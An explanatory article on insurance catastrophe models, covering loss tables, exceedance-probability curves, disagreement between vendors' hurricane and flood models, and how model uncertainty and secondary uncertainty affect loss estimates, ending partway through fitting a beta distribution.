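# Blending catastrophe models and showing model uncertainty in loss curves

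## How a catastrophe model produces a loss curve

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and the insured loss from each. Insurers use these models for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods, wildfires, terrorism and cyber attacks. The results help them set premiums, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and decide how much capital to hold. Most insurers buy their models from a small group of specialist firms, and two firms' models can give very different losses for the same buildings. The insurer then has to pick one, average them or handle the disagreement some other way. Anyone who tries to estimate the risk from advanced AI has a similar problem, with less historical data.

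Insurers simulate catastrophes because the record of past ones is short. Car accidents happen often enough for a company to price them from its own past claims. Great hurricanes are rare, so a company that relies on recent experience will tend to charge too little after a quiet spell and too much after a bad year. The usual example is Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. Estimates based on past losses were far below what the storm cost, according to the *Exposure Draft of Cat Modeling Primer* (2024) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

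### From a simulated storm to an insurer's loss

Vendors draw the boundaries between the parts of a model in slightly different places, but the work runs in much the same order everywhere.

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of simulated events. Modellers build it from the historical record and what scientists know about the physics of storms or faults. Each event has a size, a path and either an annual rate (how often the modeller expects it in an average year) or a place in a simulated year. A simulation of 10,000 years is common, according to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open-source modelling platform. These are 10,000 versions of the same year under current conditions. Latchman, in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes*, warns against reading them as a forecast of the next 10,000 years.

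Next the model calculates how intense each event is at each location, using the event's characteristics and a map of local conditions such as terrain, surface roughness and soil. For a windstorm, the model may recompute the wind field for every 15 minutes of the storm and keep the strongest three-second gust at each grid point. The resulting map is the event's footprint, which does not yet account for the buildings at each location.

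The third step adds the buildings. The insurer supplies a file with the location, construction, age, height and replacement value of everything it covers. The model then applies a vulnerability curve, which links the intensity at a building to the mean damage ratio, the share of the building's value destroyed on average at that intensity. Two neighbouring houses of the same type can suffer quite different damage in the same wind, so losses vary around that mean. This variation is called secondary uncertainty, while primary uncertainty is about which events occur. If the insurer doesn't know a building's age or construction, the model fills in an estimate. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) warns that the results include no additional uncertainty for this estimate.

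Finally, the financial module turns damage into the insurer's loss. It subtracts deductibles, caps payments at policy limits, applies any reinsurance, and adds up what remains across all the buildings the event affected. The model has to do this event by event, because applying policy terms to an average loss gives the wrong answer. In an example from the Lloyd's Market Association, there is no loss in nine years out of ten and a $100m loss in the tenth, so the mean is $10m a year. A policy that covers only the part of a loss between $20m and $40m pays $20m in one year out of ten, or $2m a year on average. Applying the policy's terms to the $10m mean would instead give a payment of zero.

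### Event loss tables and year loss tables

The output comes in one of two formats. An event loss table lists the simulated events, each with its annual rate, mean loss and spread of loss. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, give a toy version with three events:

| Event | Annual rate | Mean loss | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 500 | 1,000 |
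| 2 | 0.10 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 200 | 700 |

A year loss table instead lists simulated years, with the events and losses in each. It is easier to work with because it looks like a claims history, and an analyst can simulate one from an event loss table. The rates above add up to 0.7 events a year, so for each simulated year the analyst draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution with mean 0.7, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. For each event, the analyst picks a row of the table with probability proportional to its rate, so event 3 comes up 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the time. The analyst then draws a loss from the spread around that event's mean loss.

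Homer and Li run this for four years and draw one event, none, two and one. With every event set at its mean loss, their draws give this table:

| Year | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 200 |
| 2 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

The average annual loss (AAL) is the mean loss per year over all simulated years, here 1,200/4 = 300. The event loss table gives the AAL without simulation, as the sum of each event's rate times its mean loss: 0.1 × 500 + 0.1 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 = 180. The gap between 300 and 180 is due to chance in a sample of four years, and it shrinks as the number of years grows. This is one reason modelers run very long simulations. Moody's new US hurricane model will have 100,000 simulated years, according to Serakos in *Migrating flagship models to high-definition (HD) modeling framework*.

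### The exceedance-probability curve

Managers and regulators look at the exceedance-probability (EP) curve, and rarely at either table. The curve gives, for each loss amount, the yearly probability that losses exceed it. To get the curve from a year loss table, the analyst ranks the years from largest loss to smallest and divides each rank by the number of years. In a 10,000-year table, the 40th largest loss has a probability of 40/10,000, or 0.4%, as Verisk, a large vendor, explains in a primer for its users.

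The return period of a loss is one divided by the annual probability of exceeding it, so a loss with a 0.4% probability is a 1-in-250-year loss. A probable maximum loss (PML) is the loss at a stated return period. The name is misleading because a PML is neither probable nor a maximum, and Homer and Li note that people also use the term loosely for any large loss. The stated return period matters because it can differ by peril. According to Homer and Li, the rating agency AM Best asks insurers for a 100-year PML for wind and a 250-year PML for earthquake.

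Return periods are easy to misread. A 1-in-100 loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, as Latchman calculates. The return period also applies to only one portfolio and one set of perils, so a company exposed to ten unrelated perils or regions should expect a "1-in-100" loss from one of them about once a decade. The Lloyd's Market Association says there is no such thing as a 100-year *event*. The curve shows return periods only for losses, and a rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cause a smaller loss than a more common Category 3 that moves inland.

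Unlike AALs, points on the loss curve can't be added across perils or portfolios. Verisk gives a ten-year example in which the 1-in-5 loss is $888m for hurricane and $215m for earthquake. The 1-in-5 loss for both together is still $888m, rather than the sum of $1,103m, because the big hurricane and earthquake losses happened in different years. The analyst has to add the losses within each year before ranking the years.

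The curve also has two versions. The occurrence curve tracks the largest single event in each year, and the aggregate curve tracks the total of all events in the year. In the four-year table above, year 3 enters the occurrence curve at 300 and the aggregate curve at 500. The size of the difference depends on how often several events happen in the same year. *Catastrophe Modeling*, a worked guide for the open-source actuarial package Aggregate, fits a model to US hurricane damage with about 1.7 landfalls a year. The model's 1-in-100 loss is about $142 billion on the occurrence curve and $160 billion on the aggregate curve.

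The occurrence curve has a convenient formula. Take a loss amount x and add up the annual rates of all events whose loss is above x. If events arrive independently, the number of such events in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−sum of rates). The largest event of the year exceeds x exactly when at least one event does, so:

Probability that the largest event exceeds x = 1 − exp(−sum of the rates of events with loss above x)

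Many combinations of smaller events can reach the same total, so the aggregate curve has no such shortcut and analysts usually simulate it. The formula also fails if events cluster, with one storm making another more likely in the same season.

### A worked example

Here are five invented events for an invented insurer, with every event at its mean loss.

| Event | Annual rate | Loss ($m) | Rate × loss ($m) | Summed rate, this loss or larger | Yearly probability | Return period (years) |
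|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 950 | 1.9 | 0.002 | 0.20% | 500 |
| B | 0.010 | 500 | 5.0 | 0.012 | 1.19% | 84 |
| C | 0.018 | 250 | 4.5 | 0.030 | 2.96% | 34 |
| D | 0.050 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.080 | 7.69% | 13 |
| E | 0.120 | 30 | 3.6 | 0.200 | 18.13% | 5.5 |

The fourth column adds up to an AAL of $20m. The fifth column is the running total of the rates from the top down, and the sixth column is the result of applying the formula to each total. For event C, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.030) = 2.96%, which is the chance of at least one event in the year that costs $250m or more.

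The 1-in-100 loss is the loss at which the probability, read down the table, passes 1%. This happens at event B, so the 1-in-100 PML is $500m, 25 times the AAL. This insurer has no catastrophe loss in 82% of years. With only five events, the curve has large steps, and the 1-in-200 loss is also $500m. A real catalogue has thousands of events, so its curve has much finer steps.

The aggregate curve lies a little higher. The chance that a single event costs at least $130m is 2.96%, since only A, B and C are big enough. The chance that the year's total reaches $130m is higher, at about 3.6%, mostly because D and E can occur in the same year.

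Some sources don't use the Poisson formula. The Lloyd's Market Association adds up the rates for small examples. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article in an actuarial journal, multiplies together the probabilities that each event does not occur and subtracts the product from one. In its example, the probabilities of five hurricane categories add up to 9%. The chance of at least one hurricane is 9.0% by addition, 8.7% by the product and 8.6% by the Poisson formula. The article also assumes at most one hurricane a year, in which case addition would be right. The three methods barely differ for the rare events in the tail.

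The rates matter far more than the choice of formula. Suppose a second modeller thinks event B is half as likely, with a rate of 0.005. The AAL drops only from $20m to $17.5m, but the summed rate at $500m is now 0.007, which gives 0.70%, so the 1-in-100 loss falls one step, from $500m to $250m. The stepped curve exaggerates the effect, but the historical record is too short to distinguish a rate of 0.010 from one of 0.005, and the curve does not show that the rate was a judgement.

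### The vendors, and why they differ

Much of the literature uses names that the firms have since changed. Older papers call Verisk's models AIR, after AIR Worldwide, a name that a Verisk announcement (2026) still uses for a subsidiary. Moody's RMS was formerly Risk Management Solutions, which Moody's bought for $2 billion in a deal announced in 2021, as Carrier Management's *catastrophe modeling News* reported. Cotality was formerly CoreLogic and also owns the models once sold as EQECAT. KCC stands for Karen Clark & Company, whose founder earlier worked at AIR. Impact Forecasting is the modelling arm of the reinsurance broker Aon.

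All of these firms draw on much the same history, which leaves many questions about the risk unsettled. Nobody can directly measure how much a warm Atlantic raises the rate of US landfalls, and Verisk's *Understanding Uncertainty* acknowledges that different assumptions on such points can lead to different credible views of the risk. In 2013, according to the Lloyd's Market Association, AIR based its near-term hurricane rates only on past years when the Atlantic was warm, while RMS weighted several academic forecasting models by how well they had matched the previous five years. Vendors also calibrate their models to past industry losses, each using its own proprietary database of the building stock (Society of Actuaries, 2016). Even the cost of past storms is uncertain. When Aggregate refits its hurricane model to a different set of damage estimates, with the same storm counts, the 1-in-100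 occurrence loss rises from $142 billion to $262 billion.

The size of the gap between models depends on what they are modeling. In PropertyCasualty360's *Model wars* (2006), Karen Clark, then at AIR, said models differed by 10 or 20% in some areas and by a factor of five or more in others, depending on the peril and the place. The actuarial consultancy Milliman, in *What is a catastrophe model?*, expects two mature hurricane models to give fairly similar results for a whole portfolio but widely different ones for single buildings. Gen Re's *When two cat models diverge and neither is right* fits that expectation. The reinsurer ran identical building data for three locations in North Carolina and Florida through two models, and the results were 50% or more apart at many return periods.

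## Separating event randomness from uncertainty about the model

An insurer with two conflicting models doesn't know whether a large hurricane will hit next year or how likely one is. The loss curve in the worked example above covers only the first uncertainty, because it treats every event's rate as known.

### Two pairs of terms

Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in what happens, and it remains even if the model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the model and its parameters are right, and more knowledge could reduce it. *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization* (Miller, 1999) explains the difference with a pair of dice. How the dice land is random, but someone could find out whether they are fair by rolling them enough times.

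The other pair, primary and secondary uncertainty, depends on where in the model the uncertainty arises: in the events themselves or in the loss from a given event. It is tempting to equate primary uncertainty with randomness, and the flood modelling firm Fathom, in *Cat model uncertainty* (2026), comes close to doing so when it relates primary uncertainty to the natural variability of physical processes. That leaves out doubt about the event rates themselves. Verisk says that primary and secondary uncertainty each have aleatory and epistemic elements, so the two pairs cut across each other:

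| | Aleatory (luck) | Epistemic (doubt about the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary (which events) | Whether a hurricane hits Miami next year, given the true rate | Whether the true rate is 0.010 or 0.005 a year |
| Secondary (loss from an event) | Which of two identical houses loses its roof in the same wind | Whether the vulnerability curve for that type of house is right |

Vendors differ on which uncertainties they call primary and which secondary. Verisk counts the wind speed at a particular building as secondary, because the storm has already occurred by then, while Fathom lists wind speed under primary.

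A standard model run covers randomness (the left-hand column) much better than uncertainty about the model (the right-hand column). The catalogue of simulated events represents chance in which storms occur, and the spread around each event's mean loss represents chance in the damage (the next section explains how). To cover uncertainty about the model, a modeller has to build alternative versions of the hazard and damage modules and run the portfolio through all of them, which *Quantifying Model Uncertainty and Risk* says takes a lot of time and computing power. Fathom says models often capture only part of the epistemic uncertainty about hazard, since even a single view of the hazard takes a lot of work to build. Verisk partly addresses this by offering more than one catalogue for certain perils, such as US earthquake catalogues with and without the assumption that the chance of a fault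 rupture changes over time.

### Where the line falls

A common objection is that the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Verisk concedes that what looks random sometimes turns out to be lack of knowledge.

A model that uses one long-run rate for the number of hurricanes in a season treats the alternation of busy and quiet decades as chance. A model that uses sea temperature treats some of it as predictable, but adds uncertainty about how strong the effect is. Slides in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014) give an idea of the size of that uncertainty. Switching from long-term to near-term hurricane rates raised the AAL by 14% in AIR's model and by 40% in RMS's. The Atlantic is the same in every version, but the modeller's choice changes whether part of the uncertainty counts as event randomness or as uncertainty about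 the model. Someone who thinks that physics fully determines the path of every storm could even say that there is no aleatory uncertainty about hurricanes.

The objection seems right about the labels, but it matters much less for how insurers use them. Verisk defines aleatory uncertainty as what more data can't reduce *for a given model*, so its definition already depends on the model. Once an insurer has chosen a model, it can ask whether the uncertainty comes from luck that is new each time or from a mistake that applies every time.

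When Fathom's model has only a postcode for a building, it samples flood depths from across the whole postcode area, which is better than assuming that the building stands at the centre. But if a model drew a new position for every simulated flood, good and bad draws would cancel out over the years. The real building stays where it is, and if it stands on low ground it will flood repeatedly. The model would therefore understate the chance of a very bad run of years, however the modeller labels the uncertainty about position.

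The distinction between primary and secondary uncertainty matters less for some purposes, such as setting a premium. In *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, Dietz and Niehörster (2020) count both cells in the right-hand column as ambiguity, meaning that several probability estimates conflict and none is known to be right. Whether the models disagree about storms or about the damage to buildings, the insurer has several loss distributions and must set one premium.

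### Error from a finite simulation

There is one more source of error, which comes from the simulation itself. In a catalogue of 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-1,000 loss rests on about ten years. If the modeller ran the same model again with new random numbers, a different number of years would exceed that loss. The standard deviation of the count is about √10, or 3.2, which is 32% of ten. In general:

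Relative standard error of the probability ≈ 1 / √(number of simulated years × yearly probability)

A loss exceeded in ten of 10,000 simulated years could easily be anything from a 1-in-760 to a 1-in-1,460 loss under the same model. With 100,000 simulated years, the error for a 1-in-1,000 loss falls to 10%. The error for a 1-in-100 loss is already 10% with 10,000 years, because about 100 of those years have larger losses. These figures assume simple random draws. Verisk selects its smaller catalogues to approximate the results of larger ones, which should reduce the error.

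Verisk classifies sampling error as primary uncertainty. Like epistemic uncertainty, it can be reduced, but doing so takes only more computer time and adds no knowledge about hurricanes. Readers of a confidence interval can easily mistake sampling error for doubt about the model.

Miller found a catastrophe bond rating whose margin for uncertainty covered only simulation error. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose money if an insurer's losses pass a set threshold. This bond covered most of a $500m layer of hurricane losses above $1bn for the insurer USAA. In the AIR model, losses reached the threshold in 135 of 10,000 simulated years, a yearly chance of 1.35% with a relative error of 8.5%. The model put the investors' expected loss at 0.72% a year. The rating agency gave a "99% confidence level" 0.18 percentage points higher, a quarter above the central estimate.

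Miller then estimated the effect of the short hurricane record on the same kind of bond for three other portfolios. The 99th percentile was 190% to 230% above the central estimate, so the published margin left out most of the uncertainty. Simulation error and the error from the short record both shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving either takes four times as much. For the simulation, that means 40,000 simulated years, which is easy. For the historical record, it means about 400 years of hurricane observations, and insurers have about 100.

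### Why the average probability is not enough

Suppose two equally credible models give a 1% and a 3% chance of a disaster each year. The chance for next year is the average, 2%. An insurer that only cares about one contract for one year can use 2% and ignore the difference between the two estimates.

The average annual probability is not enough to calculate the risk over 50 years. If the 1% model is right, the chance of 50 years without the disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the 3% model is right, it is 0.97⁵⁰, or 21.8%. These average about 41%, but the chance would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, if the insurer knew that the annual probability was 2%.

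| Over 50 years | 2% for certain | 1% or 3%, equally credible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of disasters | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of none | 36% | 41% |
| Chance of three or more | 8% | 10% |

The doubt makes both a quiet half-century and a terrible one more likely, while the expected number of disasters stays the same.

This happens because, when the model is uncertain, each year's outcome changes the estimated probability for later years. Suppose the disaster strikes in the first year. The 3% model gave this outcome three times the probability that the 1% model did, so its credibility rises from one half to three quarters, and the estimated chance for the second year rises to 2.5%. If the first 50 years pass without a disaster instead, the estimate drops to about 1.5%. An insurer that knew the probability was 2% would keep that estimate in both cases.

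### Why doubt about the model does not diversify

Insurance works because independent random variation in losses averages out over many policies. An error in a shared model pushes the results of every policy in the same direction, so it doesn't average out.

A hypothetical insurer sells identical contracts in places so far apart that no event can hit two of them, and it prices them all with the same model. Every contract has a 1% chance of a loss if one version of the model is right, and a 3% chance if the other is. The table gives the standard deviation of the number of losses as a percentage of the expected number.

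| Number of contracts | 2% for certain | 1% or 3%, equally credible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700% | 700% |
| 100 | 70% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 50% |

Doubt about the model makes no difference for a single contract, but it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in total losses across a million contracts. The insurer expects 20,000 losses but will have close to 10,000 or close to 30,000, and selling more contracts doesn't help. The correlation between any two contracts is only about 0.5%, so an analyst who looked at pairs of contracts would probably dismiss it.

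The general rule is the law of total variance. Write L for the total loss and M for the model that happens to be right:

Var(L) = E[Var(L | M)] + Var(E[L | M])

E means the average and Var the variance (the square of the standard deviation). E[Var(L | M)] is the variance due to luck, averaged over the models. Var(E[L | M]) is the variance due to doubt, which measures how far apart the models' mean losses are. With 10,000 contracts, luck contributes 195 and doubt contributes 10,000. The luck term grows in proportion to the number of contracts and the doubt term grows with the square of that number, so doubt contributes more of the variance in any large enough portfolio.

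Dietz and Niehörster describe an earlier result by Berger and Kunreuther. When the probability of loss was uncertain, a risk-averse insurer's premium *per contract* rose as it insured more identical risks. The example used an average loss probability of one half, much higher than that of a catastrophe, but the same mechanism applies to catastrophes.

This argument has limits. Errors in a Florida hurricane model and a Japanese earthquake model probably have little in common, so an insurer that covers both risks can diversify away some of its model uncertainty. Most policies last a year, so the insurer can raise its prices as evidence comes in, though evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. The formula also counts only disagreement among the models on the list, so if they all share a mistake, its model-uncertainty term can be zero even though every model is wrong.

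### What the short hurricane record implies

Miller tried to measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the short hurricane record alone. The ideal method would be a bootstrap. An analyst would draw 210 hurricanes at random, allowing repeats, from the roughly 210 that hit the eastern US in a century, build a new catastrophe model from them, and repeat the process hundreds of times to see how much the results vary. Nobody can rebuild a commercial model hundreds of times, so Miller used a shortcut.

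He ran one commercial model on three insurance portfolios that each covered a large area of the US, and fitted a simple mathematical distribution to the losses per hurricane. He drew 210 losses from this distribution, refitted the distribution to those losses, and repeated this 500 times. Finally, he added the uncertainty in the average number of hurricanes per year, which was 2.07 with a standard error of 0.16.

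For return periods between 80 and 1,000 years, the 90% interval ran from about 0.5 to 2.5 times the model's loss estimate. Nearly all of the interval's width came from uncertainty about how much a hurricane costs. The interval was virtually the same when Miller left out uncertainty about how many hurricanes occur.

Miller calls this a lower bound, because it leaves out every source of error except the short record. It could also overstate the error from the short record, since the shortcut treats the record as 210 loss amounts, while a real model also draws on physics and engineering. As a rough check, he estimates that only about 14 of the 210 storms would have passed close enough to damage any given site, which gives a 90% interval of about ±50%. That agrees with the bottom of his range, but the top is far above +50%. A better check is a study by Moore that used insurers' losses from 1956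 to 1994 and no catastrophe model. Its 99th percentiles for the expected loss on three securities were 125% to 183% above the central estimates, somewhat below Miller's 190% to 230%.

Miller also argued that investors shouldn't worry about this uncertainty more than they worry about corporate bonds, whose yearly default rates have a 99th percentile 360% to 460% above the mean. He is comparing uncertainty about a fixed probability with year-to-year variation, which is close to the confusion the paper warns against.

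Miller worked at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which has published similar bands. Its *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* gives the firm's 1999 estimate for a national insurer as 50% to 230% of the PML, for return periods of 100 years or more. This is so close to Miller's result that it probably rests on the same work and shouldn't count as separate evidence. However, Guy Carpenter gives the band a 68% chance of containing the true value, while Miller's intervals are at the 90% level. If 68% is correct, a 90% band would be a good deal wider.

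By 2011 the broker had narrowed the national band and added a local one, as Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011) reported. Here is what each band would mean for an insurer whose model gives a PML of $500m:

| Estimate | Share of the PML | Range for a $500m PML |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, 1999 | 50% to 250% | $250m to $1,250m |
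| Guy Carpenter, 1999, national | 50% to 230% | $250m to $1,150m |
| Guy Carpenter, 2011, national | 60% to 190% | $300m to $950m |
| Guy Carpenter, 2011, local | 25% to 430% | $125m to $2,150m |

Guy Carpenter called its later figures crude, but the top of the local band is 17 times the bottom. A company that writes policies in a single county would face a similarly wide range.

### 972 models of Florida

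Verisk describes a study by Charles Watson and Mark Johnson, sponsored by Florida's hurricane model commission, that built hurricane models from published submodels: nine for wind, four for surface friction, nine for damage to wood-frame buildings and three statistical methods for generating storms. Combining one of each type gave 972 complete models (9 × 4 × 9 × 3). Watson and Johnson used every model to calculate the average loss cost in each of Florida's 67 counties. In most counties, the gap between the highest and lowest results was extremely wide.

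Verisk objects that the range may overstate the uncertainty, because not all of the 972 models fit past losses well. It adds that good components don't always make a good model when combined. This is a fair point, and an insurer wouldn't want to give a model that fits past losses poorly the same weight as one that fits them well.

Past losses are a weaker test of a model than they seem. The Casualty Actuarial Society slides compare RMS's estimates with actual Florida residential losses, adjusted to 2011 values. The estimated total for all the storms is 3% too low, but the estimate for Ivan is 73% too low and the one for Jeanne and Frances together is 33% too high. Hurricane Andrew accounts for half of the total, so a model that gets Andrew right will look accurate overall almost regardless of its errors on the other storms.

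Verisk also notes that its own model falls near the median of the 972 in most counties. If many of the 972 are bad models, that is weak evidence that Verisk's is good. The range could also be too narrow, because the 972 models are built from only 25 parts, all from the published literature, and an error shared across that literature would appear in every model.

### Vendor comparisons for Florida

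Florida makes vendors submit their hurricane models for review and publishes the results for a standard set of insured buildings, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can compare the models. The table combines the 1-in-100 losses from the Casualty Actuarial Society slides with the 1-in-250 losses from Mao (2014), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*. Mao's figures don't cover ARA, a smaller vendor.

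| Vendor | 1-in-100 loss, homes ($bn) | 95% interval | 1-in-250 loss, homes and businesses ($bn) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 50.6 | 48.4 to 52.7 | 93.9 | 89.9 to 99.8 |
| RMS | 47.5 | 25.8 to 74.5 | 86.3 | 65.0 to 110.0 |
| EQECAT | 56.3 | 17.9 to 103.2 | 100.5 | 53.9 to 150.9 |
| ARA | 62.1 | 43.0 to 145.7 | | |

Dietz and Niehörster cite Mao's figures as a range from $54 billion to $151 billion, to show how widely estimates of the same loss can differ, but both ends of that range come from EQECAT. The three vendors' central estimates differ by only 17%, and the vendors disagree mainly about how uncertain those estimates are. AIR's interval is about 5% either side of its estimate, far narrower than Miller's lower bound for the uncertainty from the short record alone. Most likely, the vendors counted different sources of uncertainty. An insurer that chose the model with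 the narrowest interval could therefore be choosing the one that omits the most sources of uncertainty.

The vendors also disagreed about losses from storms that had already happened. On the same set of homes, the average annual loss from the historical hurricanes was $2.7 billion in RMS's model and $4.1 billion in ARA's. Different views about how often hurricanes will strike in the future can't explain that part of the gap.

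Florida now accepts hurricane models from six organisations: Cotality, Florida International University, Impact Forecasting, KCC, Moody's and Verisk (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards*, 2026). Models that pass the same review can still disagree. Experts told Insurance Journal (2024) that loss projections from the models available to Florida insurers had often differed by as much as 50%. A single vendor's revisions can change results much less. Verisk's latest update raised its statewide average loss costs by 8.1%, according to the commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025).

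For flood, the disagreement can be far larger. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares the average annual loss per $1,000 of insurance cover across seven models. In Florida, five models gave similar results and KCC's was about 13 times lower. Some of that gap may come from differences in the buildings covered, since three of the models used the federal flood insurance programme's policies and the others used a different set of Florida properties. This is a weaker explanation for the gap between KCC and the two other models that vendors had filed with the commission, from Aon and Florida International University. Nationally, First Street's estimates were roughly twice those of the models that the federal programme uses, though First Street doesn't subtract deductibles and the others do.

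On average, the federal programme's three models estimated losses of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, close to the actual figure of $1.74 since 1978. But actual losses since 2000 were $2.37 per $1,000, which makes the same estimate look 24% too low. Nobody knows which period is the better guide to next year. Models also agree less about single buildings, much as would be expected from Guy Carpenter's local band. In a Los Angeles study cited by Dusseau and colleagues, two flood models agreed only about one time in four on which properties were at risk.

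## Secondary uncertainty, the spread of losses within one event

Losses at single buildings would vary a lot even if every vendor agreed about the hazard. An insurer that knew exactly which hurricane would hit next year still couldn't say what it would cost. Catastrophe models represent this secondary uncertainty by giving each event a distribution of possible losses. The spread changes average policy payouts and usually lengthens the tail of the loss curve.

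### From wind speed to loss

The wind speed at a given building is uncertain, so the calculation can start from several possible intensities. Oasis LMF's platform sorts them into bins and gives each bin a probability. A vulnerability matrix then lists the probability of each level of damage at each intensity. For each level of damage, the platform multiplies the two probabilities at every intensity and adds up the results. Here is an invented example for a building worth $200,000:

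| | Probability of this gust | No damage | 10% damage | 50% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gust of 45 m/s | 60% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Gust of 55 m/s | 40% | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Overall | 100% | 56% | 30% | 14% |

The overall chance of 50% damage is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. The mean damage ratio is 0.30 × 10% + 0.14 × 50% = 10%, so the mean loss is $20,000. The standard deviation is about $33,500, or 1.7 times the mean, and the most likely loss is zero.

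Verisk's model instead estimates the mean damage ratio first and then places a distribution around it. The shape of that distribution depends on the region, the peril, the building and the mean damage ratio. For example, engineered structures get different distributions from other buildings, and floods get different ones from tornadoes. The model multiplies the distribution by the building's replacement value and, where appropriate, adds demand surge, the rise in repair costs after a big disaster. It applies the policy terms last.

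### Why the policy terms need the whole distribution

Suppose the owner of the $200,000 building has a deductible of $20,000. Subtracting this from the mean loss of $20,000 leaves nothing for the insurer to pay. But there is a 14% chance of a $100,000 loss, of which the insurer would pay $80,000, so its average payment is $11,200.

Applying a policy limit to the mean loss causes the opposite error. With no deductible and a limit of $50,000, this method gives an insurer payment of $20,000. The actual average payment is 0.30 × $20,000 + 0.14 × $50,000 = $13,000, because the limit halves the largest loss.

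When terms apply to the total loss of many buildings, the result also depends on whether the buildings tend to do badly together. Dong and Wong (2000), in *Portfolio Theory for Earthquake Insurance Risk Assessment*, consider 100 locations insured for $100,000 each. The mean damage is 10% everywhere and the standard deviation at each location is 1.6 times the mean. The policyholder keeps the first $500,000 of the total loss, and the insurer passes part of the rest to reinsurers. These are the average payments:

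| Who pays | Every loss at its mean | Losses vary independently | Losses fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | $500,000 | $500,000 | $255,909 |
| Insurer | $300,000 | $300,000 | $430,486 |
| Reinsurers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $313,605 |

The mean total loss is $1m in every column. If the losses are independent, high and low losses largely cancel out. The total then has a standard deviation of $160,000, so it nearly always exceeds the deductible and the result is the same as with mean losses. If the losses are fully correlated, the standard deviation is $1.6m. The total then often falls below the deductible and sometimes far exceeds it, and the insurer and reinsurers pay for the large losses. One of the reinsurance contracts pays nothing at the mean loss but an average of $58,015 in the correlated case.

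If each building has its own deductible, the average payment depends on the spread of losses at each building, not on the correlation between buildings. Correlation still affects how much the total payment varies.

### Independent and correlated standard deviations

An event loss table summarises all this in a few numbers. Moody's current documentation, *Get ELT*, lists each event's rate, mean loss, standard deviation and exposure value, which is the most the insurer could lose.

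The RMS format that Homer and Li describe splits the standard deviation into an independent part and a correlated part. In their toy table, event 1 has an exposure of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, which is the sum of an independent 500 and a correlated 500.

When an analyst adds up losses, the independent parts of the standard deviation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the correlated parts add directly. Homer and Li divide event 1 into personal insurance, with an independent part of 400 and a correlated part of 300, and commercial insurance, with an independent part of 300 and a correlated part of 200. The independent part of the total is √(400² + 300²) = 500, and the correlated part is 300 + 200 = 500.

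Now take a portfolio of equal buildings. Each has a mean loss of $10,000, an independent standard deviation of $12,000 and a correlated one of $4,000. For n buildings, the independent part is $12,000 × √n and the correlated part is $4,000 × n. As percentages of the mean total loss:

| Buildings | Independent part | Correlated part | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120% | 40% | 160% |
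| 100 | 12% | 40% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 40% | 41.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 40% | 40.1% |

The independent part dominates for one building and is negligible for a million. The correlated part stays at 40% however many buildings the insurer covers, for the same reason that uncertainty about a shared model doesn't shrink as the insurer adds contracts.

Dong and Wong, the first of whom worked at RMS, give a formula for this split. Here f is a weight between zero (independent losses) and one (fully correlated losses):

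Standard deviation of the total = f × (sum of the standard deviations) + (1 − f) × √(sum of their squares)

The example above has f = 0.25. The formula avoids estimating a correlation for every pair of buildings, but it is an approximation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.0625, the exact standard deviation for 100 buildings would be 43% of the mean instead of the formula's 52%. The two methods agree for a single building and for very large portfolios, so the formula overstates the spread mainly for portfolios in between.

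The weight depends on what makes losses move together. Dong and Wong list local conditions such as a sedimentary basin, which can raise or lower the shaking at all the buildings in a small area by as much as one intensity level. Shared soil types and error in the equation for how shaking weakens with distance also matter. In their fitted formula for f, the coefficient for geographic spread is more than five times as large as any other.

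Their list also includes error in the damage functions. They mention that the Northridge earthquake damaged wood-frame buildings more than models had assumed. They put the uncertainty in the mean damage ratio of a single building class at 38.7% of that ratio. For a portfolio spread evenly over five classes with unrelated errors, the uncertainty falls to 38.7%/√5, or 17.3%. So the correlated standard deviation can include some model uncertainty as well as random variation.

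### Fitting a beta distribution

Many distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, so the analyst has to choose a shape. The usual choice for an event loss table is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and runs from zero to one. The analyst scales it by the exposure so no loss can exceed that amount.

Fitting by moments means choosing a and b so that the distribution has the required mean and standard deviation. Write m for the mean divided by the exposure, and s for the standard deviation divided by the exposure. Then:

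k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1, a = m × k, b = (1 − m) × k

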